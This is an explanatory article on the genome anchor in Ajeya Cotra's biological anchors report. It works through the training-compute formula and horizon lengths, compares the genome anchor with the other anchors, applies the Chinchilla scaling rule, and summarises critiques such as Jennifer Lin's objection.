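# The genome anchor: estimating AI training compute from the size of the human genome

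## Two ways to estimate AI training compute from biology

The genome anchor is one of six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out all six in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Each hypothesis uses a biological quantity, such as the number of operations a brain performs in a second, to estimate the computation needed to train a machine with comparable abilities. Cotra called these quantities anchors. The lowest estimate comes from the lifetime anchor, under which training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. The highest comes from the evolution anchor, under which it takes about as much as all animal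 brains have performed since the first neurons. The genome anchor lies between the two and combines elements of both.

### The question behind the report

Cotra did most of the work on the report between May 2019 and July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She released it that September in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she warned that the numbers were very much in flux and that the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

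The first audience was nonetheless Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, which makes grants to reduce the risks of AI. In 2021 she told the interviewer Daniel Filan that its decisions depended most on whether transformative AI had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the organisation would move money towards AI risk and could spend it on fairly specific bets, since people could already guess which institutions would build the technology and with what methods. If the technology was at least 40 years away, slower investments, such as work with high-school students, would look better. For the forecast, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

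She then tried to estimate the year in which a developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would be transformative if copied and used widely. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. To answer it, she had to estimate how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020, and when anyone could pay for it. She used the biological anchors for the first estimate and trends in hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms for the second.

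People had long compared computers with brains. Cotra told Filan that Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000, and had expected human-level AI at about that time. She thought they had underestimated the large expense of finding a brain-like program, without which such a computer is of little use. In machine learning, training is the search for that program.

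A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI gives several reasons why the report counts computation rather than data or good ideas. Researchers had proposed many of the successful methods of deep learning decades earlier, but those methods became competitive only once more computing power was available. Computation had grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012. Computation also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

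The assumption can be wrong in either direction. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), pointed out that a developer with enough computers still has to hire researchers and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter, which may be prohibitively hard. He also thought better methods might need far less computation than the report assumed. Events since then have mostly supported the focus on computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the report with foreseeing that growth in computing power would drive progress, and traces its main error to algorithmic efficiency, which improved about threefold a year when Cotra had expected roughly 30 percent. That error largely explains why her median date of about 2050 now looks too late. But it concerns the second half of her question, and doesn't show how good the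 anchors were as estimates for 2020.

### Counting the cost of training

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Training takes so many operations that the totals are written in powers of ten. For example, 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

These models are neural networks, large webs of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which the network produces an output, and a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the network performs the task well, even though nobody has written down how to do it.

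A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person and uses a thousand times the computing power of a brain therefore uses about as much computation per subjective second as the brain uses per second.

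The effective horizon length is the amount of subjective time that must pass before one can tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. A language model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once. A model that plays the strategy video game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute match to get a win or a loss. In her conversation with Filan, Cotra gave the extreme case of an animal that lives for some years and either reproduces or does not. Each trial counts as one data point, however long it takes.

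The horizon can be much shorter than the task. A match of the video game Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Horizon is also different from noise. A developer can compensate for unreliable feedback by running many trials in parallel and averaging the results, but this doesn't shorten a trial that takes a year of subjective time.

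For the hypotheses that go through model size, training computation equals the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, times the subjective seconds in one data point (the horizon), times the number of data points. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year, with everything else fixed, multiplies training computation by about 30 million.

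### Evolution as the outer loop, a lifetime as the inner loop

A human being is the product of two processes that resemble training, one nested inside the other. The outer loop is natural selection, which over hundreds of millions of years spread the genetic variants that helped animals survive and reproduce. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime, as a brain with a given design gains experience. The counterpart in machine learning is meta-learning, where researchers train a model to be good at learning new tasks by itself.

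Cotra thought it likely that evolution, the outer loop, had shaped learning within a lifetime, the inner loop, in detail. Brain architecture, motivation, attention and the rules by which synapses change all affect how quickly an animal learns, and selection could act on each. Comparing humans with machines suggests that this mattered a great deal. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players need a few years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Some of the human advantage may come from other sources, such as richer experience, so the comparison cannot show how much evolution contributed.

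The two anchors at the ends of the range differ in how much of the outer loop a developer has to run. Researchers need only a lifetime's worth of compute if they can write down a way of learning as good as a baby's, but they need as much as evolution used if they have no better way to find one than natural selection had.

### The lifetime anchor

The calculation starts from the brain's computing speed, which Joe Carlsmith had studied separately for Open Philanthropy. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. At one to ten FLOP per firing, the central estimate is roughly 1e15 FLOP/s. Nerve cells may also compute internally, but synapses outnumber them about a thousand to one, so each cell would have to do about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. People who suspect that the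 brain does more computation elsewhere will want a higher number, and Cotra allowed for a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

She took a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time from infancy to peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

This is only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar. Cotra thought it was too little and raised the median by three orders of magnitude, to about 1e27 FLOP, for several reasons. Existing models needed the experience of hundreds or thousands of human lifetimes and still fell well short of transformative. Babies may start with knowledge that a new network lacks, such as a sense that objects have edges or a readiness for grammar. She also briefly compared technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human products cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture, a worse ratio than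 for the energy they use in operation. Growing a brain to adulthood seemed to her more like manufacture. These reasons don't determine an exact factor, and she called her choice of a thousand somewhat arbitrary.

Cotra made a second correction based on what companies had already tried. Training AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If budgets of that size could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, or at least earned enormous sums from a lesser version. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions towards the upper end. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to about 1e28 FLOP.

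Even the raised figure would require a model to learn far more efficiently than the networks of 2020 did. Suppose a model somewhat larger than the brain runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and has 1e15 parameters. Training it with 1e28 FLOP would give it 1e12 subjective seconds of experience, or one second per thousand parameters. Trends in machine learning suggested it would need vastly more data. The hypothesis could still hold if a much smaller model were enough, or if researchers found a way to learn from much less data than the trends suggested.

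### The evolution anchor

For the other end of the range, Cotra multiplied the length of evolutionary history by the computation going on in animal brains at a typical moment. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 1e16 seconds. The second factor is harder to pin down, and she settled it with nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Some 1e21 of them are alive at any time. At about 10,000 FLOP/s each, they jointly perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s each come to 7e24, slightly less than the worms. Since humans were rare or absent for almost all of the period, while very small animals were probably always abundant, she let the nematodes stand for the average:

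1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP.

The raw evolution figure exceeds the raw lifetime figure of 1e24 by 17 orders of magnitude. Seven come from the longer time and ten from the faster rate of computation, since all animal brains together perform 1e25 FLOP/s and a single human brain performs 1e15.

Cotra left the evolution median at 1e41, although she saw ways to do better than nature. Ecology sets the size of animal populations, which are probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which animals survive. She weighed this against the computation her total omits, such as the evolution of the precursors of neurons. Machine learning had already beaten natural selection by a wide margin on some tasks. For example, AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft, which the earliest animals with neurons could not have done, and its entire training used less computation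 than all animal brains together perform in one second.

Later writers have argued for both higher and lower figures. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the estimate counts the brains but leaves out the environment in which they evolved, which a developer would also have to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected alternative estimates. Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take about 1e60 FLOP. Converting the sunlight that reached the planet into computation at the physical limit of efficiency gives 1e45 FLOP. Another argument raises the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude because observers like us can exist only where evolution succeeded, perhaps unusually fast. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency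 of the human body and arrived at 2e40 FLOP, which they regard as an upper bound. The estimates differ widely because some cover the computation evolution performed and others cover what a computer would need to repeat it.

### The neural network anchors

Cotra placed three hypotheses between the two extremes. They take only the speed of the brain from biology and get the rest from trends in machine learning. They assume a model that runs at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the estimate for the brain, to allow for cruder human designs. A typical network of that speed would have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and the amount of training data would grow a little more slowly than the parameter count. The hypotheses differ in their horizons. The short horizon is 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of about 1e31 FLOP. The medium horizon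 is 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), with a median of about 3e34. The long horizon is a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years), with a median of about 1e38. As a rough check, training on one year-long data point per parameter would take 3e14 × 3e7 seconds × 1e16 FLOP per second, or about 1e38 FLOP, which matches the long-horizon median. The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and a horizon of years, but replaces the 3e14 parameters with a far smaller number, the size of the human genome in bytes.

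## The genome anchor and its calculation

Under Cotra's genome anchor, a transformative model would perform roughly as many FLOP per subjective second as the human brain and have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The genome has about three billion letters of DNA, and four letters fit in a byte, so the model would have about 750 million parameters. Cotra assumed that the amount of training data depends on the number of parameters in the same way as for the neural network anchors.

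The hypothesis is based on how evolution produced large brains. Natural selection searched over compact genomes that coded for large brains, so it never had to directly search the far bigger space of all possible large brains. Cotra thought that human researchers might be able to do something similar, so that training would have to find only a genome's worth of numbers.

A model with 750 million parameters was not large by the standards of 2020. Microsoft's code-completion service IntelliCode Compose used a language model with about 370 million parameters, and its competitor TabNine used one with about 1.5 billion. The hypothesis is unusual because it also requires a model of this size to compute as fast as a brain, performing more than ten million operations per parameter in every subjective second.

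### The formula

In symbols, Cotra's formula for the hypotheses that go through model size is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Its central value is 1e16, ten times her estimate for the brain.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. For the genome anchor it ranges from 3e7 to 1e9 subjective seconds, or from about 1 year to 32 years.
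- P is the number of parameters, with a central value of 7.5e8 and about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction.
- K and a are constants that convert the number of parameters into a number of data points, K × P^a. Their central values are about 1700 and 0.8.

Larger models need more data because they have more parameters to set during training. With an exponent of 0.8, doubling the parameters multiplies the number of data points needed by about 1.7. The constants K and a came from theory and from models already trained, none of which was trained on data points that each lasted years.

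The range for H is log-uniform, so a horizon between 1 and 2 years is as likely as one between 10 and 20. The middle of the range is about 1.7e8 subjective seconds, or a little over 5 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's full definition of the horizon, which also includes a level of confidence. A developer who demands more confidence therefore faces a longer horizon on the same task.

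A smaller problem shows how the formula works. Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. A person needs hours of play to learn such a game well, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and gave it 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The number of data points is then 1700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10, and the total is

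3,600 × 1e11 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25 FLOP.

At her optimistic 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this would cost about $200 million. Her printed calculation has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but its answer, 2e25, is correct for 3e9 parameters.

### The result, and a discrepancy

With the genome anchor's central values, the number of data points comes to

1700 × (7.5e8)^0.8 ≈ 2.1e10,

which is nearly 30 per parameter. Each data point lasts about 1.7e8 subjective seconds, and the model performs 1e16 FLOP in each of those seconds, so training takes

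1e16 × 1.7e8 × 2.1e10 ≈ 4e34 FLOP.

But Cotra stated a median of about 3e33 FLOP, roughly twelve times lower. Her description of the genome anchor doesn't explain the difference, which may come from how she combined the inputs. She used probability distributions for both K and a, and if some of the distributions are lopsided, the median of the result can differ from what the formula gives at the central values.

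Cotra's other medians don't match the formula either. With 3e14 parameters, it gives about 2e32 FLOP for the short-horizon neural network anchor (she stated 1e31), 2e35 for the medium (she stated 3e34) and 2e38 for the long (she stated 1e38). The formula's results are too high by factors of about 20, 7 and 2, so no single correction to K would fix them all. Epoch AI gave different values for some of the medians, about 1e33 for the genome anchor, 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long. Medians that vary this much between two accounts of one model are probably accurate to about an order of magnitude. Cotra warned that the draft might contain errors.

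The stated median of 3e33 FLOP corresponds to about 1.7 billion data points, or slightly more than two per parameter. One data point per parameter would give 1.3e33 FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. Cotra used this simpler rule in a rough calculation about mice in the same chapter. So the stated median may reflect a lower data requirement than the constants 1700 and 0.8 imply, though this is a guess.

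3e33 FLOP is the figure to use for the genome anchor because it is the stated median of the distribution she actually presented for this hypothesis. The formula still shows how much the result changes when an input changes, since K cancels out of any such comparison.

A total of 3e33 FLOP is about a billion times the 2.5e24 FLOP that, according to Epoch AI, Google used to train PaLM, a large language model from 2022. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this computation would cost $30 quadrillion, a few hundred times the world's annual economic output. The model would have to go through some 1.7 billion trials of more than five years each.

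This estimate also assumes the algorithms of 2020, and better ones reduce the compute required. At the 30 percent yearly improvement that Cotra expected, the requirement would fall to about 6e32 FLOP by 2026. At the threefold yearly improvement that Astral Codex Ten reports, it would fall to about 4e30. Both figures assume that methods developed for ordinary networks help just as much with a model that has very few parameters for its speed, and the hypothesis gives no particular reason to expect that.

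### Why the horizon is long

Unlike the neural network anchors, the genome anchor comes only with a long horizon. Epoch AI explains this by the anchor's similarity to evolution. Under this hypothesis, training searches over something like a genome and rarely gets information about how good a genome is. One important difference is that training uses gradients, while evolution had to try mutations and keep those that happened to help.

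Cotra based the horizon length on the ability that training must produce. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does. For most of the time that evolution was shaping this ability, a generation probably lasted several months or years. If evolution needed that long to favor a slightly better learner over a slightly worse one, a developer may need a similar amount of subjective time to distinguish them. She called generation length a naive default and thought the true horizon could be much shorter. The upper limit of 32 years is longer than human ancestors needed to grow up and reproduce.

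As an example of training with such a horizon, she imagined a population of AI agents that compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. The training program would reward each agent for how well it had done over the whole episode. In a more ordinary task, a model might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and get a human's verdict only at the end.

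The total depends heavily on the long horizon. If one subjective second were enough to judge a change, the formula would give 1e16 × 1 × 2.1e10, or about 2e26 FLOP, instead of 4e34. That would cost around $2 billion at the price above. Dividing the stated median by the same factor, about 2e8, gives an even lower figure of about 2e25. A short-horizon genome anchor would therefore be well below the lifetime anchor, whose median is about 1e28 FLOP. But the short horizon would remove the reason for taking the parameter count from the genome, because evolution found the genome by testing whole lives.

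The horizon matters much less within Cotra's range. Moving it from the middle to either end changes the result by a factor of about six, giving between 5e32 and 2e34 FLOP when the other inputs keep the values used for the stated median.

The horizon also affects how long training takes, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Cotra noted that a model with such long data points would have to run far faster than a human, or training would take too long. Running faster shortens training without changing the total number of operations. At a thousand times human speed, a trial of five and a half years takes about two days. If a developer ran a million trials at once, 1.7 billion of them would still take more than nine years.

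It might be possible to run the model for only part of a trial. Cotra pointed out that for some tasks, the model may only have to act near the beginning, after which the consequences unfold without it. She expected a simulated environment to need much less computation than the model itself. If the model acted during only a tenth of each five-year trial, the computation spent on running it would fall by a factor of ten, though the result would still take five years to arrive.

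### How much the parameter count and the brain estimate matter

The formula raises the parameter count, P, to the power 0.8, so a thousandfold change in P changes the number of data points and the training computation by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). The stated median of 3e33 FLOP, which is based on 750 million parameters, would fall to about 1e31 with 750,000 parameters and rise to nearly 1e36 with 750 billion.

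These two cases are the approximate limits of the range that Cotra allowed. She copied the range's width from her uncertainty about how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model might be, rather than deriving it from genetics. She also centred the range on exactly the size of the genome, although she had raised the brain's speed tenfold. A similar tenfold increase in parameters would multiply the result by about six and bring the median to 2e34 FLOP. She acknowledged that a more careful version would require comparing human-designed architectures with the genome and determining how much of the genome concerns the relevant parts of brain development. These corrections could move the estimate in opposite directions.

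Using bits instead of bytes as the unit would change the estimate by an amount well within the uncertainty she allowed. A byte has eight bits, so a hypothesis with one parameter per bit would have eight times as many parameters and need about five times as much computation.

An error in F carries over directly to the result. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adapts the bio anchors model to his own views. His best guess for the AI model's speed is half an order of magnitude below the brain's, or about 3e14 FLOP per subjective second. With that change alone, the genome anchor's median falls by a factor of about 30, to 1e32 FLOP.

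The same change would lower the neural network anchors by much more, a factor of about 500. A slower model has fewer parameters under those hypotheses, so it needs less data as well as less computation for each subjective second. In the genome anchor, the parameter count comes from the size of the genome, so a mistake about the speed of the brain doesn't affect the amount of data.

### Comparison with the long-horizon neural network anchor

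The genome anchor is most similar to the long-horizon neural network anchor. Both assume the same speed for the model, and in both, training has to produce an ability that takes a long time to assess. They differ mainly in the number of parameters.

| | Genome anchor | Long-horizon neural network anchor |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 1e16 |
| Horizon, middle of the range | about 5 years | about 1 year |
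| Parameters | 7.5e8 | 3e14 |
| Data points, from the formula | 2e10 | 6e14 |
| Training FLOP, from the formula | 4e34 | 2e38 |
| Training FLOP, median stated by Cotra | 3e33 | 1e38 |

The neural network has 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome anchor, so it needs about 30,000 times as many data points (400,000 to the power 0.8), a difference of 4.5 orders of magnitude. The genome anchor's longer horizons offset part of this difference. Its range starts at one year, while the long-horizon network's range starts at about 12 days, so a typical data point lasts more than five times as long in the genome anchor. The formula's two results therefore differ by 3.7 orders of magnitude.

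The stated medians are further apart, by 4.5 orders of magnitude. This equals the effect of the parameter count alone, probably by coincidence, given the discrepancies in the medians. On either set of figures, the genome anchor requires less compute than the other anchor only because of its smaller parameter count, and would otherwise require more.

The small parameter count also brings the genome anchor close to the medium-horizon neural network anchor, though the two have little else in common. The genome anchor's median is 3e33 FLOP, about a tenth of the medium-horizon anchor's 3e34. The medium-horizon network has 3e14 parameters and learns from trials that typically last about nine hours. The genome anchor uses far fewer trials, each lasting years.

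### The Chinchilla rule

Cotra expected the exponent a to matter less for the genome anchor than for the neural network anchors, because researchers had already trained models with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. If the data requirement were known exactly for a model with a billion parameters, but the exponent were wrong by 0.2, the estimated number of data points would be off by about 6 percent at 750 million parameters and by a factor of 12 at 3e14 parameters. She gave this as one reason her distribution for the genome anchor is narrower than the others, although the narrower range of parameter counts contributed more.

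In 2022, DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger language model and more training text. It found that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion, which implies an exponent of 1 rather than 0.8. It trained its Chinchilla model accordingly, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. At that ratio, the number of data points would be 20 × P instead of 1700 × P^0.8.

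A commenter on *Training compute optimal large language models*, an online discussion of DeepMind's paper, calculated from this that if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than existing ones, training it would take ten times more computation than Cotra's report had estimated. For the neural network anchors, that would delay transformative AI by a few years.

For the genome anchor, the Chinchilla rule gives 1.5e10 data points, where Cotra's constants give 2.1e10. This lowers the formula's result from about 4e34 to 3e34 FLOP, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties. The two rules agree at about 4.4 billion parameters, and the genome anchor is not far below that size. The long-horizon neural network is far above it and would need about nine times as much data as under Cotra's constants. The gap between the two hypotheses therefore grows from 3.7 to 4.9 orders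 of magnitude.

The rule doesn't explain why the stated median is so low, because its result is still about nine times higher than 3e33. Anyone who starts from the stated median and its two data points per parameter would therefore have to raise the estimate by that factor. The parameter count also matters more under the rule, because with an exponent of 1, a thousandfold change in P moves the result by three orders of magnitude instead of 2.4.

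A commenter in the same discussion argued that the finding should shorten timelines overall. If developers had been dividing their computation badly, they could now reach any given level of performance with less computation. This helps less with the genome anchor than when developers can choose the model's size, because biology sets both the size and the speed, and only the amount of data can be adjusted.

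The figure of 20 is uncertain. According to *Now this is forecasting*, researchers who tried to replicate DeepMind's scaling law found inconsistencies in the data the company had presented. Because the rule is proportional, a true value of 10 or 40 would only halve or double the genome anchor's result. Applying the rule to this hypothesis at all is a bigger assumption. Chinchilla received a training signal from every token, while a genome-sized model would get one after several subjective years, and it could need a quite different number of signals per parameter.

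## What the genome anchor leaves to training

In her 2021 interview with Filan, Cotra called the genome anchor "conceptually halfway in between" the lifetime and evolution anchors. The lifetime anchor assumes that researchers can write down a baby's way of learning, and the evolution anchor assumes that they have to repeat evolution's work to find one. The genome anchor assumes that they have to find a specification as large as the genome, but can search for it about as efficiently as they search for an ordinary network's parameters.

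### Three research teams

Imagine three research teams that each want to build a machine able to learn as well as a person.

The lifetime team has a newborn's complete learning program, so it only has to run the program and supply 32 years of experience. This takes 1e24 FLOP at the brain's rate of computation.

The genome team doesn't have the program, but it has a language for writing such programs and a machine that grows a brain from any program in that language. Each program is 750 million bytes long, and nearly all possible programs produce brains that learn badly or not at all. The team therefore grows a brain, lets it live in a simulated world for several years, scores its performance and uses the score to improve the program.

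The evolution team has neither the language nor the machine. It starts from something like a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells, Cotra's example of a primitive beginning, and relies on natural selection for the rest. The first animals with neurons started with more, because they already had DNA and cells that developed according to it. Genes also encode much of the machinery that builds a brain, so natural selection could improve the language and the text together.

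Cotra described two versions of the hypothesis to Filan, and the arithmetic is the same for both. In the two-stage version, which matches the genome team's steps of growing a brain and then letting it learn, the parameters specify how a baby-like model develops, and that model then learns. In the one-stage version, the parameters belong to the working model itself, which has very few of them for the amount of computation it does. The designers would have to build the heavy reuse of each parameter into the architecture, and this would do the job of the brain-growing machine. Filan said he didn't understand how the one-stage version could work, and Cotra agreed that both versions were strange by the standards of existing models.

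| | Lifetime team | Genome team | Evolution team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must still find | nothing | the text | the language, the machine and the text |
| Total experience, in seconds | 1e9 | 3e17 | 1e37 |
| FLOP per second of experience | 1e15 | 1e16 | 1e4 |
| Training FLOP | 1e24 | 3e33 | 1e41 |

The table uses the unadjusted figure for the lifetime anchor and the stated median for the genome anchor. For the evolution anchor, total experience is the combined time lived by all animals, approximated as a population of 1e21 nematodes over 1e16 seconds.

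### How much work remains

The genome anchor requires about 30 million times (3e7) less computation than the evolution anchor. The saving comes entirely from needing less experience, about 3e19 times fewer seconds than animals lived through during evolution. Each of those seconds takes 1e12 times more computation, which offsets part of the saving. This is because the genome anchor assumes a brain-sized model in every trial, while in Cotra's estimate the typical animal in evolution was a worm performing 10,000 FLOP/s.

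A team might save more computation by starting with small brains and enlarging them as the text improved. Cotra mentioned a model that grows during training as one way a developer might use the evolution anchor's computation. The genome anchor's formula instead counts the computation of a full-size brain from the first trial.

The genome team's experience consists of about 1.7 billion trials of five and a half years each. The population research organisation PRB estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so the team gets about one trial for every 70 human lives. Those lives were only the last stretch of evolution's search, which had already produced a large-brained ape before the first human was born.

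The estimate allows for few trials, so it depends on gradient descent getting much more information from each trial than natural selection gets from a life. A life affects the next generation's genomes only through the number of surviving descendants, which is largely a matter of luck. Gradient descent can use the result of one trial to adjust all 750 million parameters at once.

The genome anchor leaves far more to training than the lifetime anchor does. A single trial takes about 1.7e24 FLOP, slightly more than all of training under the lifetime anchor, because the model does ten times as much computation per second as the brain for about a sixth of the time. Training as a whole takes as much computation as three billion human childhoods.

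The genome team ends up with a program that can learn as well as a newborn, which is roughly what the lifetime team started with, and still has to train it. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, 32 years of learning would add 1e25 FLOP, which is negligible next to 3e33 FLOP.

### The numerical midpoint

The genome anchor is also near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint between 1e24 and 1e41 is about 3e32 FLOP, and the genome anchor's median of 3e33 is one order of magnitude above it. If the lifetime anchor's final median of 1e28 replaces the raw 1e24, the midpoint rises to about 3e34, one order of magnitude above the genome anchor.

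The inputs happen to put the genome estimate between the lifetime and evolution estimates. The genome calculation uses the speed of the brain, as the lifetime calculation does, but it doesn't use the length of a childhood, the age of the first neurons or the number of nematodes.

A shorter horizon would remove the coincidence. If each trial lasted a day and the number of trials stayed the same, training would take about 1.5e30 FLOP. With hour-long trials, it would take about 6e28 FLOP, close to the lifetime anchor's final median. People would still supply the language and the machine and leave the text to training, so the hypothesis would remain a conceptual midpoint. Its position on the scale therefore doesn't independently support Cotra's description.

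### Four premises

Cotra didn't lay out the argument for the genome anchor in numbered steps, but it needs four premises:

1. Evolution searched over compact genomes rather than over brains.
2. People can supply a developmental mapping, the process that turns a compact specification into a much larger network.
3. Gradient descent can search the resulting space about as well as it searches the parameters of ordinary networks.
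4. One trial lasts about as long as a generation.

The premise about evolution is the easiest to accept. Animals pass on their genomes, while most of what their brains have learned dies with them. The genome also has less than one byte for every 100,000 synapses, which is far too little to list the brain's connections one by one, so evolution must have produced something more compact than a wiring diagram. Even so, the genome's bytes may correspond better to a model's learning algorithm than to its parameters.

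The genome anchor assumes a developmental mapping that expands a genome-sized set of parameters into a brain-sized network. Without one, a developer would have to train every parameter of an ordinary brain-sized network, and the estimate would rise to that of the long-horizon neural network anchor, 1e38 FLOP. The mapping therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of about 30,000. Cotra thought researchers could either learn how the genome directs the growth of the brain and imitate it, or invent a mapping at least as effective without understanding the biology. Existing experiments with small specifications of large networks are relevant to the second approach.

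A mapping from short texts to large networks is useful only if at least one text produces an excellent learner. The human genome proves that such a text exists for nature's mapping. It is easy to invent another mapping that expands a short text into a large network, but without similar proof, a team could search it for a long time before concluding that none of its texts produces a good learner.

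The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to grow brains. This is reasonable if growth is modeled as an abstract mapping, because setting each of a network's 3e14 connections would have to take more than five billion operations before growing the network took as much computation as the trial that follows. A faithful simulation of dividing and migrating cells might well exceed that. Cotra raised a similar worry about evolution, since simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

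The calculation depends most on the premise about gradient descent, because it justifies using a data requirement from ordinary networks. Cotra thought there was very little evidence for this premise. The path to a good specification might be less direct than in ordinary training. The model might need training much closer to the point where it stops improving, or gradients might be unusable. In any of these cases, she expected the number of data points to rise faster with the number of parameters than it does for ordinary networks.

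Her formula shows how much compute this could add. If the exponent a were 1 instead of 0.8 and K stayed the same, the number of trials would rise by a factor of about 60, and the estimate would rise to 2e35 FLOP. With an exponent of 1.2, the estimate would be about 1e37 FLOP. At about 1.65, training would take as much compute as evolution. Cotra expects the exponent to matter little here, but her reason assumes that a genome-like model needs about as much data as an ordinary network of the same size, which is the point in doubt.

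Losing gradients altogether could be worse. The crudest substitute is to change one parameter at a time and test whether the result improves. Finding which way to adjust every parameter would then take 750 million trials. If each training step required this, the total would be about 2e42 FLOP, more than the evolution anchor. This is a pessimistic case, because better methods of trial and error would need fewer trials. But even a sequence as short as the genome, with three billion letters, has so many possible versions that their number has 1.8 billion digits. A compact specification therefore saves little if the developer has to search blindly for the right one.

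Cotra pictured long-horizon training as involving agents that compete and cooperate, and she allowed for reinforcement learning, evolutionary methods or both. The scaling law in her formula comes mostly from models trained with gradients, so it might not hold for a developer who had to rely on evolutionary methods.

Of the four premises, only the one about the length of a trial would clearly reduce the compute needed for training if it were false. It is based on how long evolution took to compare learners, which is weak evidence about how long a developer would need. Astral Codex Ten now calls it unlikely that general AI will require horizons of years.

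### Lin's objection

The mapping and the search have to work together, because a developer needs a space that contains a good learner and is regular enough for a feasible search to find it. In a critique shared in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify such a space.

Lin's target was the evolution anchor, which Cotra used as a rough upper limit on what training could require. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of Lin's account, a developer running evolution again would need a complex environment like the one in which animals evolved, and a range of possible architectures like the range evolution explored. The developer would also need a way to connect the architectures to the environment, for example by simulating bodies with senses and limbs. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin didn't expect the environment to be a technological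 obstacle, but she thought running it could take up a significant part of the computation.

The range of architectures worried her more. She thought evolution had searched a much larger space than that of the algorithms available in 2020, and that researchers didn't know how to describe the difference. The brain's network has a more complicated layout, in which signals travelling forwards and backwards may both be essential to intelligence. The rules for updating its state also seem more complicated than those of artificial networks. Its architecture can change during an animal's life, while researchers normally fix an artificial network's architecture before training. Neural architecture search, in which programs look for good network designs, had not explored layouts like the brain's in any depth.

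Lin suggested first measuring the space of possible genomes, then working out how much compute various search methods would need. An exhaustive search would give an upper limit, but one that is useless in practice for a space that large. Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't quantify the objection and noted only that it would raise the evolution anchor.

The objection applies even more directly to the genome anchor. The thought experiment gives the genome team a language and machine that define the kind of space Lin said nobody could specify. A commenter on *A review of the bio anchors report* said a real team might draw the space too narrowly and leave out the architecture it needs, or draw it so widely that even 1e44 FLOP would not be enough to find that architecture. In the first case, no amount of computation would help. Lin could imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking far more than 30 years.

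Evolution shows that the first part of Lin's condition can be met, because a space containing a general intelligence exists. The genetic code and the machinery of development define that space, and natural selection found a human-level learner in it without foresight. A developer could in principle copy that machinery, but would have to understand brain development well enough to simulate it with a tolerable amount of compute and in a form that gradient descent could use. Evolution also doesn't show that anyone could search that space with 3e33 FLOP.

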